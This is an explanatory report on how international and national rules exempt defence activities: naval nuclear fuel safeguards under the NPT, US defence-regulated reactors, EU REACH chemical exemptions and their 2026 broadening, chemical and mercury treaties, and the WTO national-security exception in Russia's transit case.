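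One open question is when the military activity begins. Enriching uranium and making fuel are much the same operations whether the fuel is for a power station or a submarine. If these steps count as military, a state could remove enriched uranium from inspection years before it has a submarine. The word "only" in the paragraph favours the narrower reading, under which safeguards continue until the fuel goes into the naval reactor.

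The other question is what replaces safeguards in the meantime. Noah Mayhew, writing for the European Leadership Network in 2023, expects the arrangement to include other verification measures, but the text guarantees only figures from the state. Seals on a reactor or visits to a submarine base would have to be negotiated or come from other parts of the safeguards agreement.

### What the weapon states offer

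The NPT doesn't require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, but all five have made voluntary offers. Each government lists facilities that the IAEA may inspect, and the IAEA, which has a limited budget, chooses a few. The American offer excludes activities with direct national-security significance, and the US government can take a facility off the list. Nothing in a weapon state is under safeguards unless the government offers it, whereas a state without nuclear weapons starts with all its nuclear material under safeguards and needs paragraph 14 to take some out.

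During the NPT negotiations, West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would burden their nuclear industries while American competitors were exempt. To address this commercial concern, President Johnson promised in 1967 to open American civil plants to the same inspections. This dealt with the unequal burden, at least on paper, but gave the IAEA no information about the American military stockpile. That now matters for submarines, because uranium for an Australian vessel would come from stocks that IAEA inspectors have never measured.

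### The first three programmes

Canada announced plans for nuclear-powered submarines in 1987 and gave them up two years later, so paragraph 14 remained untested. Three states without nuclear weapons now have nuclear submarine programmes. Australia is acquiring eight submarines through AUKUS, its 2021 partnership with the United Kingdom and the United States. Brazil has been developing its own submarine for decades, and South Korea published its basic plan in May 2026. The table draws mainly on Rauf (2026), *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, a critical study by a former IAEA official. It also uses Korea JoongAng Daily's account of the IAEA's first report about South Korea, *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*.

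| | Australia | Brazil | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Uranium enriched to 93% or more | Uranium enriched to below 20% | Uranium enriched to 20% at most |
| Where it comes from | Sealed reactor units from the US or UK | Brazil's own enrichment and fuel plants | Korean fuel plants, using imported enriched uranium |
| Refuelling | None | Every 7 to 10 years, or sooner | As seldom as possible |
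| Safeguards clause | Article 14 | Article 13, "special procedures" | Article 14 |
| First submarine | Early 2030s, American-built | 2030s | Launch in the mid-2030s |

Most national agreements keep the paragraph numbers of the model agreement, so diplomats speak of "Article 14 arrangements". Brazil's agreement, which also includes Argentina and the two countries' joint inspection agency, ABACC, numbers its clauses differently.

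Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Ordinary power reactors use about 3 to 5 percent, and weapons typically use more than 90. Australia would therefore receive the most dangerous material, but it would be sealed inside a reactor, and Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Brazil's fuel is much less useful for a bomb, but Brazil has the technology to enrich it further. The 20 percent limit gives less protection than it seems to, because reaching it takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to get from natural uranium to weapons grade.

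South Korea is somewhere in between. The Arms Control Association's *South Korea Announces Plans for Nuclear-Powered Submarines* warns that if the country enriched the fuel itself, it could use the same technology to make weapons-grade uranium. Importing enriched uranium for the submarines would avoid that risk. However, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors* (2025), the November 2025 summit statement that approved the submarines also promised American support for a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea.

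### How much uranium, and what inspectors could see

The IAEA measures the stakes in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded, and for highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more) it is 25 kg of uranium-235. Navies do not publish how much uranium a submarine core contains. Unofficial estimates for American and British designs range from about 200 to 500 kg. At the upper figure and 93 percent enrichment, the calculation for Australia is:

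- 500 kg × 0.93 = 465 kg of uranium-235 in each submarine
- 465 ÷ 25 = 18.6 significant quantities in each submarine
- 18.6 × 8 = about 149 significant quantities in the fleet

With 200 kg in each core, the fleet would hold about 60 significant quantities. For uranium enriched below 20 percent, the IAEA sets the significant quantity at 75 kg of uranium-235, because the material needs further enrichment for use in a weapon. A tonne of uranium enriched to 19.75 percent, the kind Brazil or South Korea might use, contains 197.5 kg of uranium-235, or about 2.6 significant quantities.

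These figures measure how much material would be outside ordinary safeguards, not how likely anyone is to make weapons from it. To make a weapon from the uranium in a submarine, Australia would have to cut open the hull and reactor, handle fuel that becomes intensely radioactive once the reactor has run, separate the uranium chemically and make it into metal. Its American and British partners would also notice that the submarine was missing.

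Rauf proposes that the IAEA measure a submarine's uranium before the supplier seals the reactor, photograph and mark the sealed unit, and check the marks when the unit leaves service. While the submarine is in service, inspectors could examine seals in port, take samples at naval bases and confirm that Australia has no equipment for removing fuel. They would not see the reactor's full design or follow the submarine at sea, and they could not measure the uranium in a running reactor.

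A seal shows whether someone has opened a reactor, but not how much uranium it originally contained. The scheme therefore depends heavily on the first measurement, which would have to take place inside an American or British military programme, where the IAEA has no right to be. Rauf puts question marks after several of his proposals, including the seals on the reactor compartment and any review of the classified design.

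Each refuelling of Brazil's submarine would let inspectors count the fuel elements going in and coming out, but it would also give somebody a chance to remove one. Rauf therefore wants inspectors present throughout and a hatch in the submarine's design that gives access to the reactor compartment. Brazil has also not accepted the Additional Protocol, so the IAEA has weaker means of looking for undeclared enrichment or reprocessing.

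### Who should settle the terms?

China, with support from Russia, has led the opposition to AUKUS at the IAEA. It objects to the transfer of weapons-grade uranium to a state without nuclear weapons, and it wants all member states to help decide how the IAEA will monitor the fuel. The AUKUS governments reply that the NPT's drafters foresaw naval propulsion, that the treaty permits transfers at any level of enrichment if they are consistent with relevant safeguards obligations, and that the IAEA may negotiate with individual states in confidence. The British ambassador, Kitsell (2025), for example, gave this reply in the speech *Nuclear safeguards*.

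The AUKUS governments have the better legal case. The NPT forbids helping another state make nuclear weapons, and its safeguards requirement for exports covers material supplied for peaceful purposes, but it does not ban supplying fuel for a submarine. Mayhew adds that the United States and the Soviet Union for decades supplied other countries with highly enriched uranium for research reactors. That precedent is weaker than it sounds, because research reactors are peaceful installations normally under safeguards, whereas AUKUS involves a new kind of transfer, for military use.

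China's institutional argument deserves more attention because the first arrangement will set a precedent for every later one, and governments that had no part in writing it will have to accept it. According to Rauf, the AUKUS governments at first said they would set the highest non-proliferation standard for everyone, then retreated under criticism and claimed to be setting terms only for themselves. Neither position prevents a later applicant from asking for only the minimum that paragraph 14 requires. Australia may well accept strict checks because it has little to hide beyond its partners' reactor designs, but a more suspect state could decline them.

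Opponents have proposed that a special committee of the IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors negotiate a model arrangement. Mayhew considers this unrealistic because a model that suits Australia's sealed reactors would be a poor fit for the fuel Brazil makes itself, and because the last such committee, which ran from 2005 to 2007, agreed on no recommendations. He would have the IAEA's staff handle the talks and then send the result to the Board "for appropriate action", but he concedes that this phrase is unclear. It could mean that the Board approves the arrangement or only that it takes note of it. The AUKUS governments insist that nobody will bypass the Board, but this promise means little until it is clear whether the Board can refuse an arrangement.

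The talks with Australia were still going on in June 2026, according to the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna's *Agenda item 11* (2026). They covered how to divide the new sites into accounting areas, and inspectors had already visited relevant locations and taken environmental samples. The arrangement does not exist yet, so statements about how it will work are forecasts. The three governments promised that the IAEA would be able to confirm that Australia had diverted no declared material and hidden no activities. Rauf expects instead that several thousand kilograms of uranium across the three countries will be completely outside safeguards.

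South Korea has moved faster through the formal steps. It asked for Article 14 talks in September 2026 and held a first technical meeting with the IAEA on 8 October. In a report that the Board discussed in November, the IAEA said that South Korea had met its reporting obligations and that the agency was satisfied with its engagement. The IAEA also noted that it had concluded every year since 2007 that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. Rauf recalls that in 2004, before that run of conclusions began, the IAEA's director general reported past South Korean experiments with enrichment and plutonium separation that the government had failed to declare.

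According to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*, China's ambassador, Li Song, told the Board on 18 November that the Board and all member states should decide how to monitor the South Korean fuel. He called the project the second transfer of nuclear material for non-peaceful purposes, after AUKUS. The United States replied that the IAEA already has the authority to negotiate such arrangements, and the European Union praised Seoul's reporting. Talks will continue through 2027.

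The supplier may influence the outcome more than the Board does. A senior South Korean official told Korea JoongAng Daily that Washington would not provide nuclear material if the consultations with the IAEA went badly. A state that must import its fuel therefore has a strong reason to accept checks beyond the minimum. Brazil does not face this pressure because it enriches its own uranium.

### An American defence route around the civil regulator

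Safeguards address the diversion of nuclear material, not whether a reactor is safe to run. Because the Convention on Nuclear Safety does not cover submarines, Australia has created a separate regulator, the Australian Naval Nuclear Power Safety Regulator. This is a parallel military regime, in which safety standards and inspectors for the armed forces replace the civil ones. The United States has had such a regime for its naval reactors for decades and is now extending defence oversight to reactors that private companies would own.

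American civil reactors need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency. The Atomic Energy Act does not require one for reactors that the Defense Department acquires for military purposes, or for facilities that contractors build and operate for the account of the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons complex. Executive Order 14299, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, relies on these exclusions. It directs the Army to have a reactor that the Army itself regulates running at a domestic base by 30 September 2028. It also directs the energy secretary to authorize privately funded reactors on the department's sites, partly to power data centres for AI, and to begin designating data centres at or linked to those sites as critical defence facilities. The first of these reactors is meant to be running by November 2027.

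The Army's reactor falls under an ordinary military exclusion. The data-centre reactors are harder to fit into the law, because one private company would pay for the reactor and another might use much of the power. Whether such a plant operates "for the account of" the Energy Department depends largely on the contract. A 1974 statute also requires an NRC licence for certain demonstration reactors meant to show that a design is suitable for commercial use. The department's lawyers can argue that a defence designation makes the purpose governmental. But if supplying an AI data centre is enough to make a reactor a defence matter, the exclusion could cover a large part of the new reactor industry.

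The order may also conflict with the Convention on Nuclear Safety. A private plant that sells electricity to a data centre looks like a land-based civil nuclear power plant. If it is one, the convention requires the United States to keep the plant's regulator effectively separate from any body promoting nuclear energy, and promoting nuclear energy is one of the Energy Department's jobs. The American government could reply that the plant is military, or that a test reactor is not a power plant. The treaty has no court, so other members could only raise the point at a review meeting.

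By the end of 2025 the results were modest. The Energy Department had chosen eleven projects from ten companies for a reactor pilot programme under a companion order that also bypasses NRC licensing. One company, Valar Atomics, had achieved a chain reaction at very low power in an experiment with Los Alamos National Laboratory. No reactor in the programme had supplied power to a data centre. The Defense Department's own transportable reactor, Project Pele, was still under construction.

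Officials say the route is a way to get reliable power to defence sites quickly, and point out that the department and its predecessors have built and overseen reactors since the 1940s. The Navy's reactors have a strong safety record, but the weapons complex left widespread contamination. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, warned when the orders came out that bypassing the regulator would make a serious accident more likely. In January 2026 NPR reported that the Energy Department had rewritten its internal safety rules for the pilot reactors and shared them with the companies but not the public. The department said that cutting unnecessary rules would not jeopardize safety.

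Speed is the strongest argument for the defence route, although the civil route is not always slow. The NRC gave Kairos Power a permit to build a test reactor in December 2023, just over two years after the company applied, but the company still needed a licence to operate it.

The two routes also connect, because another order that Trump signed on the same day tells the NRC to create a faster path for designs that the Energy or Defense Department has already tested. When a company applies for a civil licence for such a design, the NRC is to review only the risks that arise from the new use, not those that the department has already addressed. A safety judgment made under a defence exclusion could thus become part of the civil licence for every later copy of the reactor.

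## How do chemicals rules exempt defence uses?

The aviation and nuclear clauses mostly exempt specifically military things, such as an aircraft in air force service or the reactor in a submarine. Military uses are harder to separate with chemicals, because an air force's paint stripper may come from the same factory as an airline's. The European Union's main chemicals law therefore covers defence suppliers by default, and each member state can exempt substances that its armed forces need. Until 2026 governments could do this only "in specific cases", but a new regulation has removed that limit.

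### What REACH requires

The EU adopted REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) in 2006. A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply data on its hazards. The EU can also restrict a dangerous substance by banning or limiting particular uses. Under the stricter authorisation process, the EU lists a substance and sets a "sunset date", typically three years later, after which nobody may use it without permission for that specific use. The authorities review each permission after 4, 7 or 12 years.

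These periods are short compared with the life of defence equipment. The European Defence Agency's *Study on the Impact of REACH and CLP European Chemical Regulations* (REACHLaw, 2016) reports that a weapon system can take 20 years to develop, stay in production for 30 and remain in service for 50. Designers usually choose the maintenance chemicals at the start, and replacing one later means testing and certifying the equipment again. The standard example is chromates, cancer-causing chromium compounds that protect aircraft from corrosion. Their sunset dates began in September 2017, when the industry still had no mature substitute for critical parts.

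Article 2(3) of REACH lets member states allow exemptions "where necessary in the interests of defence". A national authority may exempt a defence use from one requirement, such as authorisation, or from the whole regulation. Workplace safety and pollution laws still apply, and civil uses of the same substance remain under REACH.

### One application, step by step

One exemption application pending in 2016 concerned explosives used to train sniffer dogs. A research organisation bought the explosives, made them into training kits and supplied the kits to military and police dog centres, replacing them every year to avoid contamination. One of the explosives, 2,4-dinitrotoluene, is a carcinogen on the authorisation list. Its sunset date had passed in August 2015, and nobody had applied for authorisation.

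Most EU governments had by then signed a code of conduct on defence exemptions, which they adopted in March 2015 through the European Defence Agency, where they cooperate on military equipment. Under the code, an applicant must show four things.

1. **It cannot reasonably comply.** The code makes an exemption a last resort. Here the ordinary route would have been an authorisation, which requires a costly dossier on risks and alternatives for a small quantity of explosive.

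2. **It cannot substitute.** This is easy to argue for the kits, because the purpose is to teach a dog the smell of that particular explosive. It is harder for a cleaning solvent.

3. **The use serves defence.** Army dogs clearly qualify. But the national police used the same kits, and it was unclear whether "defence" included internal security. On a narrow reading, a ministry could exempt the army's kits and leave the police without them.

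4. **People will be as safe as under REACH.** Signatories undertake to provide "the highest safety and traceability standards possible", according to the European Defence Agency's *Member States adopt Code of Conduct on REACH*. A common application framework sets minimum standards, which draw heavily on REACH itself.

The applicant therefore still does much of the work that the civil route requires. The main difference is who judges it. The European Commission decides on civil authorisations, after ECHA's expert committees have given opinions and the public has had a chance to comment. One national government decides on a defence exemption, and it need not publish its reasons.

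### One market, many procedures

REACH replaced a patchwork of older rules partly so that a company could sell the same substance across the EU on the same terms. The defence exemption brought back some of the variation, because each state designed its own procedure. States differed over who could apply, how long an exemption lasted and whether the applicant had to submit a chemical safety assessment.

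The consultants asked governments how many exemptions they had granted, and the Agency compared national procedures with the code. The table combines both sets of findings as of late 2016. The United Kingdom was still an EU member then, and Norway takes part in the Agency's work from outside the EU.

| Country | Exemptions granted | National procedure compared with the code |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 63 | Not yet in line |
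| Germany | 15 | In line |
| United Kingdom | 10 | In line |
| Poland | 6 | Had not signed |
| Finland | 3 | Small differences |
| Norway | 3 | In line |
| Cyprus | 1 | Not known |
| Austria, France, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Sweden | 0 | In line |
| Belgium | 0 | Small differences |
| Romania | 0 | Not yet in line |
| Portugal | 0 | No procedure yet |

The Agency had no figures for another twelve states. Of the 98 exemptions known from EU members, 69 came from Greece and Poland, neither of which was following the code. Eight EU members followed it fully. Germany and the United Kingdom had granted 25 exemptions, and the other six had granted none. The counts are only a rough guide, since one state's exemption might cover a single product while another's covers every military use of a substance. Still, the governments that used the exemption most seem to have been the least influenced by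 the code.

The larger difficulty was that each exemption applied only in the country that granted it. Suppose a German firm coats a fighter's wing panels with a chromate primer under a German exemption and ships them to Italy for assembly. If Italian workers need the same primer to touch up scratches, the assembly plant needs an Italian exemption, and Italy had granted none. A modern military aircraft can have around 30,000 suppliers, and the countries that build the Eurofighter jet divide its production among themselves, so the same problem can arise many times in a single programme.

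Governments had chosen this reading of Article 2(3), although the article itself does not mention territory. One defence ministry argued that an exemption granted in one state was valid throughout the EU. The REACH entry for the paint stripper dichloromethane lets member states allow certain uses "on their territories", and the ministry reasoned that the drafters would have put the same words in Article 2(3) if they had meant to limit exemptions to one state. This is a reasonable argument from the text, but it would let the most lenient government decide for everyone, and workers could end up handling a substance in a country that had refused to exempt it.

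Signatories to the code agreed to set up ways of recognising each other's exemptions, but only voluntarily and in accordance with national law. They also agreed to publish their procedures, though not the exemptions themselves. In 2022 governments adopted a similar code for exemptions from the EU's rules on hazard labels. According to the European Defence Agency, every member signed except France.

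### What the industry said it cost

More than 100 organisations in 20 EU countries and the United States responded to the consultants, including 32 defence companies and 13 defence ministries. Large companies reported that REACH added up to €7 million a year to their costs, and smaller ones up to €200,000 to €300,000, not counting research into substitutes. Because of REACH, 77.5 percent of companies had lost access to some substance, mixture or component, but only 8 percent said the resulting disruption had cost them business.

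Among the companies, 78.6 percent had stepped up their search for substitutes, which is the aim of the authorisation process. But 51 percent said their research budgets had not grown to match, and only 5.4 percent thought the work had produced better products. Because of REACH, 41 percent had improved their protective measures. Most of the others said older workplace laws already required enough protection.

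Among the study's applications for authorisation that covered military uses, the average cost to society of giving up the substance was €1.77 million for every €1 of benefit. This figure needs care because it relies on analyses supplied by the applicants, who wanted permission. It is also a simple average of ratios, so a few cases with almost no measurable health benefit could account for most of it. It suggests that some applications were not worth the time spent on them, but it is a poor guide to chromates, where the health risk to workers is real.

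Ninety percent of the companies that answered wanted REACH to exclude defence fully or partly. So did 73 percent of the ministries, though that figure is based on at most thirteen answers.

An exclusion would not have solved the supply problem, though, because removing a legal bar does not oblige anyone to make the chemical. Armed forces are often minor customers, and the manufacturer may close the production line when civil buyers switch to something else. A later study for the Agency, covering five other EU chemicals laws, also concluded that defence exemptions would not guarantee long-term supplies.

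The defence exemption can also lead regulators to overlook military uses, because they sometimes assume that Article 2(3) will cover them. The EU's original proposal to restrict decaBDE, a flame retardant, exempted civil aircraft but not military ones, and the omission lasted until the European Defence Agency raised it with ECHA in 2015.

### The 2026 change

In June 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying a range of laws so that Europe could rearm faster. Parliament approved the chemicals part in September 2026 by 530 votes to 125, with 12 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament supports new defence readiness measures* (2026). The result is Regulation (EU) 2026/2382 of 21 October 2026, which takes effect on 23 November.

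The old Article 2(3) allowed exemptions "in specific cases for certain substances". The agreed text, set out in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), removes "in specific cases" and "certain" but still requires the exemption to be necessary in the interests of defence. A ministry that previously exempted one primer for one type of fighter can now arguably exempt every substance used in ammunition, in a single decision with no end date. The regulation makes parallel changes to the laws on hazard labelling and on biocides, such as disinfectants and wood preservatives.

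The European Commission's *Defence Readiness Omnibus* (2025), a staff paper on the proposal, presents the change as a clarification. In the preamble, the legislators wrote more candidly that it was appropriate "to broaden the scope of existing national defence exemptions" (reproduced in Europalov's *Forsvarsberedskap og tilrettelegging av forsvarsinvesteringer knyttet til farlige stoffer (Omnibus V)* (2026), a Norwegian record of EU legislation).

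The Commission argues that the need is urgent because Europe underinvested in weapons production for decades and then ran its stocks down further by supplying Ukraine. Companies and armed forces had told it that governments used the exemption too sparingly, that regulators considered defence needs too late and that applications risked leaking sensitive information. The Commission also argued that deterring a war protects the environment, since a war would do far more damage than the chemicals. That is true, but the same argument would justify almost any exemption that helped the armed forces even slightly.

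The Commission expects all the chemicals changes together to save the whole defence industry only €35.8 million a year, about what five large companies might spend at the top of the 2016 study's range. It concedes that data on the sector are poor and that its estimates rely heavily on internal judgement. The argument for the change is therefore mainly about speed and access to materials, which are harder to price.

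The Commission also expected no harm to the environment, because protection standards would stay the same. Yet it listed increased use of defence exemptions as a possible indicator of success. More exemptions would leave protection unchanged only if each came with safeguards equivalent to REACH. The article does not require such safeguards, and the voluntary code that does has no legal force. The Commission also acknowledged that governments sometimes withhold data on security grounds, which makes the effects of chemicals law on defence hard to monitor.

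### From "demonstrably necessary" to "justified"

Three committees of the European Parliament, responsible for defence, the environment and industry, wanted a stricter test. Their version, summarised in the European Parliament's *Defence readiness and facilitating defence investments and conditions for defence industry*, would let governments grant an exemption only where it was "demonstrably necessary and proportionate" to a specific defence requirement. Applicants would have to show that the exemption was essential for maintaining a defence capability. Governments would have to protect soldiers, civilian staff and contractors who handled the substance. Where possible, they would also monitor soil, water and air near bases and training areas.

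The committees also dealt with factories that serve both defence and civil markets, where an exemption could give one company an advantage over its civil competitors. The exemption would normally cover only the defence output. If a company could prove that separating the two was technically impossible, a government could exempt the whole production line, except for substances that cause cancer or harm reproduction. The old article did not clearly allow such whole-line exemptions.

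The new Article 2(3) contains none of this. A recital in the preamble remains, under which governments should allow exemptions "only where justified as necessary in the interests of defence". Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties of their own. The wording is also weaker. "Demonstrably" would have required evidence, whereas "justified" can mean no more than giving a reason. "Proportionate" would have made a ministry weigh the harm to workers against the military benefit. The preamble does mention balancing defence needs with a high level of protection for health and the environment, but the article does not.

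There is a reasonable case for the softer text. Governments know their own armed forces' needs, and a detailed test of proof would slow decisions that the law was meant to speed up. It would also give companies and campaigners more grounds to challenge an exemption in court, where military details would become evidence. EU courts can review how a government uses the article under either wording, but the final text gives them a less detailed standard for judging a decision.

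The evidence better supported the committees, however. The 2016 study traced the trouble mainly to cautious national policies, exemptions that applied only in the country that granted them, and suppliers that left the market. Dropping "specific cases" may reassure officials who took those words as a reason to refuse, but the article still leaves each exemption to an individual state and does not require other states to recognise it. If some governments now grant broad exemptions and others keep to the code, the rules companies face will differ more between countries than before.

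### Stockholm: exemptions agreed in advance

The EU could not widen every exemption in this way, because some of its chemicals rules implement international treaties. The Stockholm Convention of 2001 bans or restricts persistent organic pollutants, which break down slowly and build up in people and animals. Once the convention's members list a chemical, a government that accepts the listing can use only the exemptions in the treaty and cannot add one for defence.

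Armed forces must therefore make their case before a chemical is listed. A committee of experts first checks whether the proposed chemical meets the criteria and assesses its risks. It then considers possible control measures and their economic effects, and governments can ask for exemptions at this stage. The members make the final decision at their conference.

This route can work for defence. When the members listed Dechlorane Plus, another flame retardant, in 2023, they included a temporary exemption for aerospace, space and defence uses. The exemption was public, applied to every country on the same terms and had an end date. But armed forces must know years ahead which chemicals they rely on, and this is hard because defence manufacturers are often six to eight suppliers away from the company that registers a substance. Many learn that a product contains the substance only when the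 substance disappears from the market.

Regulation 2026/2382 adapts to this constraint by requiring the Commission and member states to consider defence readiness when they collect and submit information for the committee. It also lets governments leave sensitive defence information out of their reports under the EU law that implements the treaty, as long as this does not undermine their reporting duties under the treaty itself.

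### Minamata: military products left out

The 2013 Minamata Convention on Mercury requires its members to stop making and trading listed products that contain mercury, including certain batteries, lamps and thermometers. The list excludes "products essential for civil protection and military uses". Governments do not have to apply for this exclusion or register it, and it does not expire.

Under the treaty, a government that needed more time to phase out a civil product had to register an exemption with the secretariat. The entry was public and lasted five years, with one possible extension. The treaty does not say who decides which military products are "essential", which in practice leaves the decision to each government.

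The exclusion probably does little environmental harm. The largest source of mercury emissions is small-scale gold mining, and military switches and lamps are a tiny part of the problem. The exclusion also applies only to the product ban. The treaty's rules on storing mercury and disposing of mercury waste have no military clause, so a discarded military lamp should get the same treatment as any other. But members need not report what they keep under the exclusion, so any estimate of its size is a guess.

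### The Chemical Weapons Convention: binding the armed forces

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and now has 193 members, mainly governs what armed forces may do, so a defence carve-out would have defeated its purpose. Members must never develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and must declare and destroy any they have. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check compliance.

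The treaty still allows ordinary military uses of toxic chemicals. It defines a chemical weapon largely by purpose, as a toxic chemical intended for anything other than permitted uses, which include military uses that do not depend on the chemical's toxicity. For example, an air force may burn hydrazine, which is poisonous, as rocket fuel, but may not fill a shell with it to poison people. The quantities must also fit the stated purpose, so a government can't justify a warehouse of nerve agent as material for testing gas masks.

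The treaty lets a country hold no more than one tonne in total of the most toxic agents, those on Schedule 1, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes such as testing masks and antidotes. The country may make them in one small declared facility, with smaller amounts allowed at a few other sites. A tonne of nerve agent could in theory kill a huge number of people, but the cap is far too low to rebuild an arsenal like the roughly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that Russia alone declared. Governments must report each year what they made and used, and inspectors visit the facility.

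These inspections take place inside military sites and could expose secrets, a problem other regimes avoid by excluding such sites. The treaty addresses this through managed access, a procedure that lets inspectors check what they came to check without seeing everything else. Managed access matters most in a challenge inspection, which any member can request at any site in another member's territory if it suspects a violation.

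- The requesting country gives the location and its concern. The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, can stop the inspection within 12 hours, but only by a three-quarters majority.
- The inspected country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. The two sides then negotiate how far the team may go, and access must begin within 108 hours of its arrival in the country.
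- The inspected country may put away papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to whether particular agents are present. It may also let inspectors choose a certain number of rooms at random instead of seeing them all.
- If it refuses full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way.

Suppose inspectors suspect that a missile depot contains nerve agent. The army can cover the guidance systems and refuse to discuss the missiles' range. The inspectors can still swab a bunker to find out whether the agent is there, because a chemical test can show this without revealing much else.

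The OPCW's routine verification has a strong record. Its inspectors verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, finishing when the United States destroyed its last munitions in July 2023. The record on undeclared weapons is weaker. In 2018 a Novichok nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, a year after the OPCW had confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Russia denied Britain's accusation that it was responsible, and Britain asked the OPCW only to identify the substance. In the treaty's first 25 years no government requested a challenge inspection, which would be the hardest test of managed access.

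The 1998 US act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. The treaty contains no such right and does not allow reservations to its articles. Using this power to block a challenge inspection would be lawful under US law but would breach the treaty.

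## Can an outside body review a claim of national security?

The American law on chemical weapons inspections treats a claim of national security as enough to settle a matter. Trade law is where governments have argued most fully about whether such a claim is enough. When one WTO member accuses another of breaking the rules, a three-person panel appointed for the dispute hears both sides and writes a report. Since 2019, panels have ruled on security claims by Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States. The European Union's Court of Justice has reviewed similar claims for longer and with more effect.

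### The words "which it considers"

The GATT caps tariffs and restricts discrimination between trading partners. Under paragraph (b) of Article XXI, its security exception, a state may take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but only if the action fits one of three subparagraphs:

- (i) it relates to nuclear materials
- (ii) it relates to trade in arms, or in other goods that supply a military establishment "directly or indirectly"
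- (iii) the state takes it in time of war "or other emergency in international relations"

The dispute is about how much the words "which it considers" leave to the state's judgment. On the narrowest reading, the state judges only whether its action is necessary. A wider reading also lets it decide what its essential security interests are. The widest also lets it decide whether one of the three circumstances exists, which makes the clause wholly self-judging and leaves a panel nothing to examine.

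In 1975 Sweden set quotas on shoe imports, arguing that it needed a domestic footwear industry in case of war. Other governments doubted that this had much to do with security, and Sweden dropped most of the quotas two years later. On the widest reading, Sweden's claim alone would have justified the quotas. On the other two, a panel could have asked which war or emergency Sweden had in mind.

For seventy years, no trade panel decided whether it could review a claim of national security. In 1949 the members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) rejected a Czechoslovak complaint about American export controls by a vote, without a panel. When Nicaragua challenged an American trade embargo in 1985, the United States agreed to a panel only if it would not examine the security claim. The panel concluded that it could not determine whether the United States had broken the agreement.

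### What the drafters feared

The drafters argued over the clause in Geneva in July 1947. The Dutch delegate feared "a very big loophole". Several peace treaties from the Second World War were still unsigned, he said, so his country could call the situation an emergency and protect its farmers to secure its food supply. The American delegate, whose government had proposed the clause, replied that it had to allow real security measures but could not exempt anything relating to a state's security interests, because that "would permit anything under the sun". By an emergency he meant something like the two years before the United States entered the war, when it already had strict controls on trade.

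The American delegation had been divided. Its War Department member wanted each state to interpret the exception for itself, with no recourse to dispute settlement. Others feared that some countries would abuse such a clause, and one said it would be better to abandon the whole charter than accept it. The delegation voted for outside review. Pinchis-Paulsen, a trade lawyer who has studied the archives, considers American practice a useful guide to the clause because the United States had so much influence over its design.

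Part of the record also supports the current American position. Australia asked whether security measures would remain open to dispute settlement. The American delegate said yes, but added that nobody could claim that a state acting under the exception was violating the charter. An affected country could still "seek redress of some kind". Washington can read this as a promise of compensation without review, but it can equally mean that a measure breaks no rule if it meets the conditions, in which case somebody still has to check whether it does.

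### The test in Russia's case

Ukraine brought the first case to produce a ruling on the exception. From January 2016, Russia required trucks and trains carrying Ukrainian goods to Kazakhstan to enter Russia from Belarus rather than directly from Ukraine, and attached further conditions. In July it extended the requirement to goods for Kyrgyzstan and banned the transit of many products. The GATT guarantees freedom of transit, and the panel later said that Ukraine would have had a good initial case in normal times.

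Russia argued that a WTO panel could not review its national-security claim at all. In *Russia* (2019), the panel rejected this argument because the three subparagraphs of GATT Article XXI(b) limit a state's discretion, and they would be pointless if the state could also decide whether they applied. The panel then reviewed the claim by working through five questions.

1. Was there a war or other emergency in international relations? The panel decides this for itself. An emergency can be armed conflict, latent conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic quarrels do not count unless they give rise to military interests or interests in law and order. Here the UN General Assembly had recognised that the situation involved armed conflict.

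2. Did the state act during the emergency? This is a matter of dates. Russia had introduced its restrictions between 2014 and 2016, after relations broke down.

3. What are the state's essential security interests? The state defines them, but it must do so in good faith, and it cannot simply relabel ordinary trade interests. It must also describe them well enough to show that they are genuine. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more detail the panel expects.

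4. Could the measures plausibly protect those interests? They fail only if they are so remote from the emergency that nobody could believe the state adopted them for that purpose.

5. Were the measures necessary? The state alone decides, and the panel does not ask whether a milder measure would have worked.

Russia had to explain very little to pass the third step. To avoid disclosing sensitive information, it would not name the emergency and instead put a "hypothetical question" to the panel about unrest in a neighbouring country, refugees and the loss of control over a border. It then pointed to a passage in one of Ukraine's own trade reports that mentioned Crimea and the war in the east. The panel called this "minimally satisfactory", which was enough because the conflict was so obvious. On the fourth step, Ukraine argued that Russia was punishing it for its trade deal with the EU. The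 panel replied that the deal was closely connected to the events that led to the emergency. Restricting traffic across a border affected by armed conflict was therefore a plausible security measure, and Russia won.

The panel expressly declined to ask who was responsible for the emergency. A state can therefore cause a conflict and then rely on it to restrict its victim's trade. This is troubling, though a trade panel would have struggled to rule on responsibility for the war. The United States objected instead that the panel had made Russia's argument on Russia's behalf.

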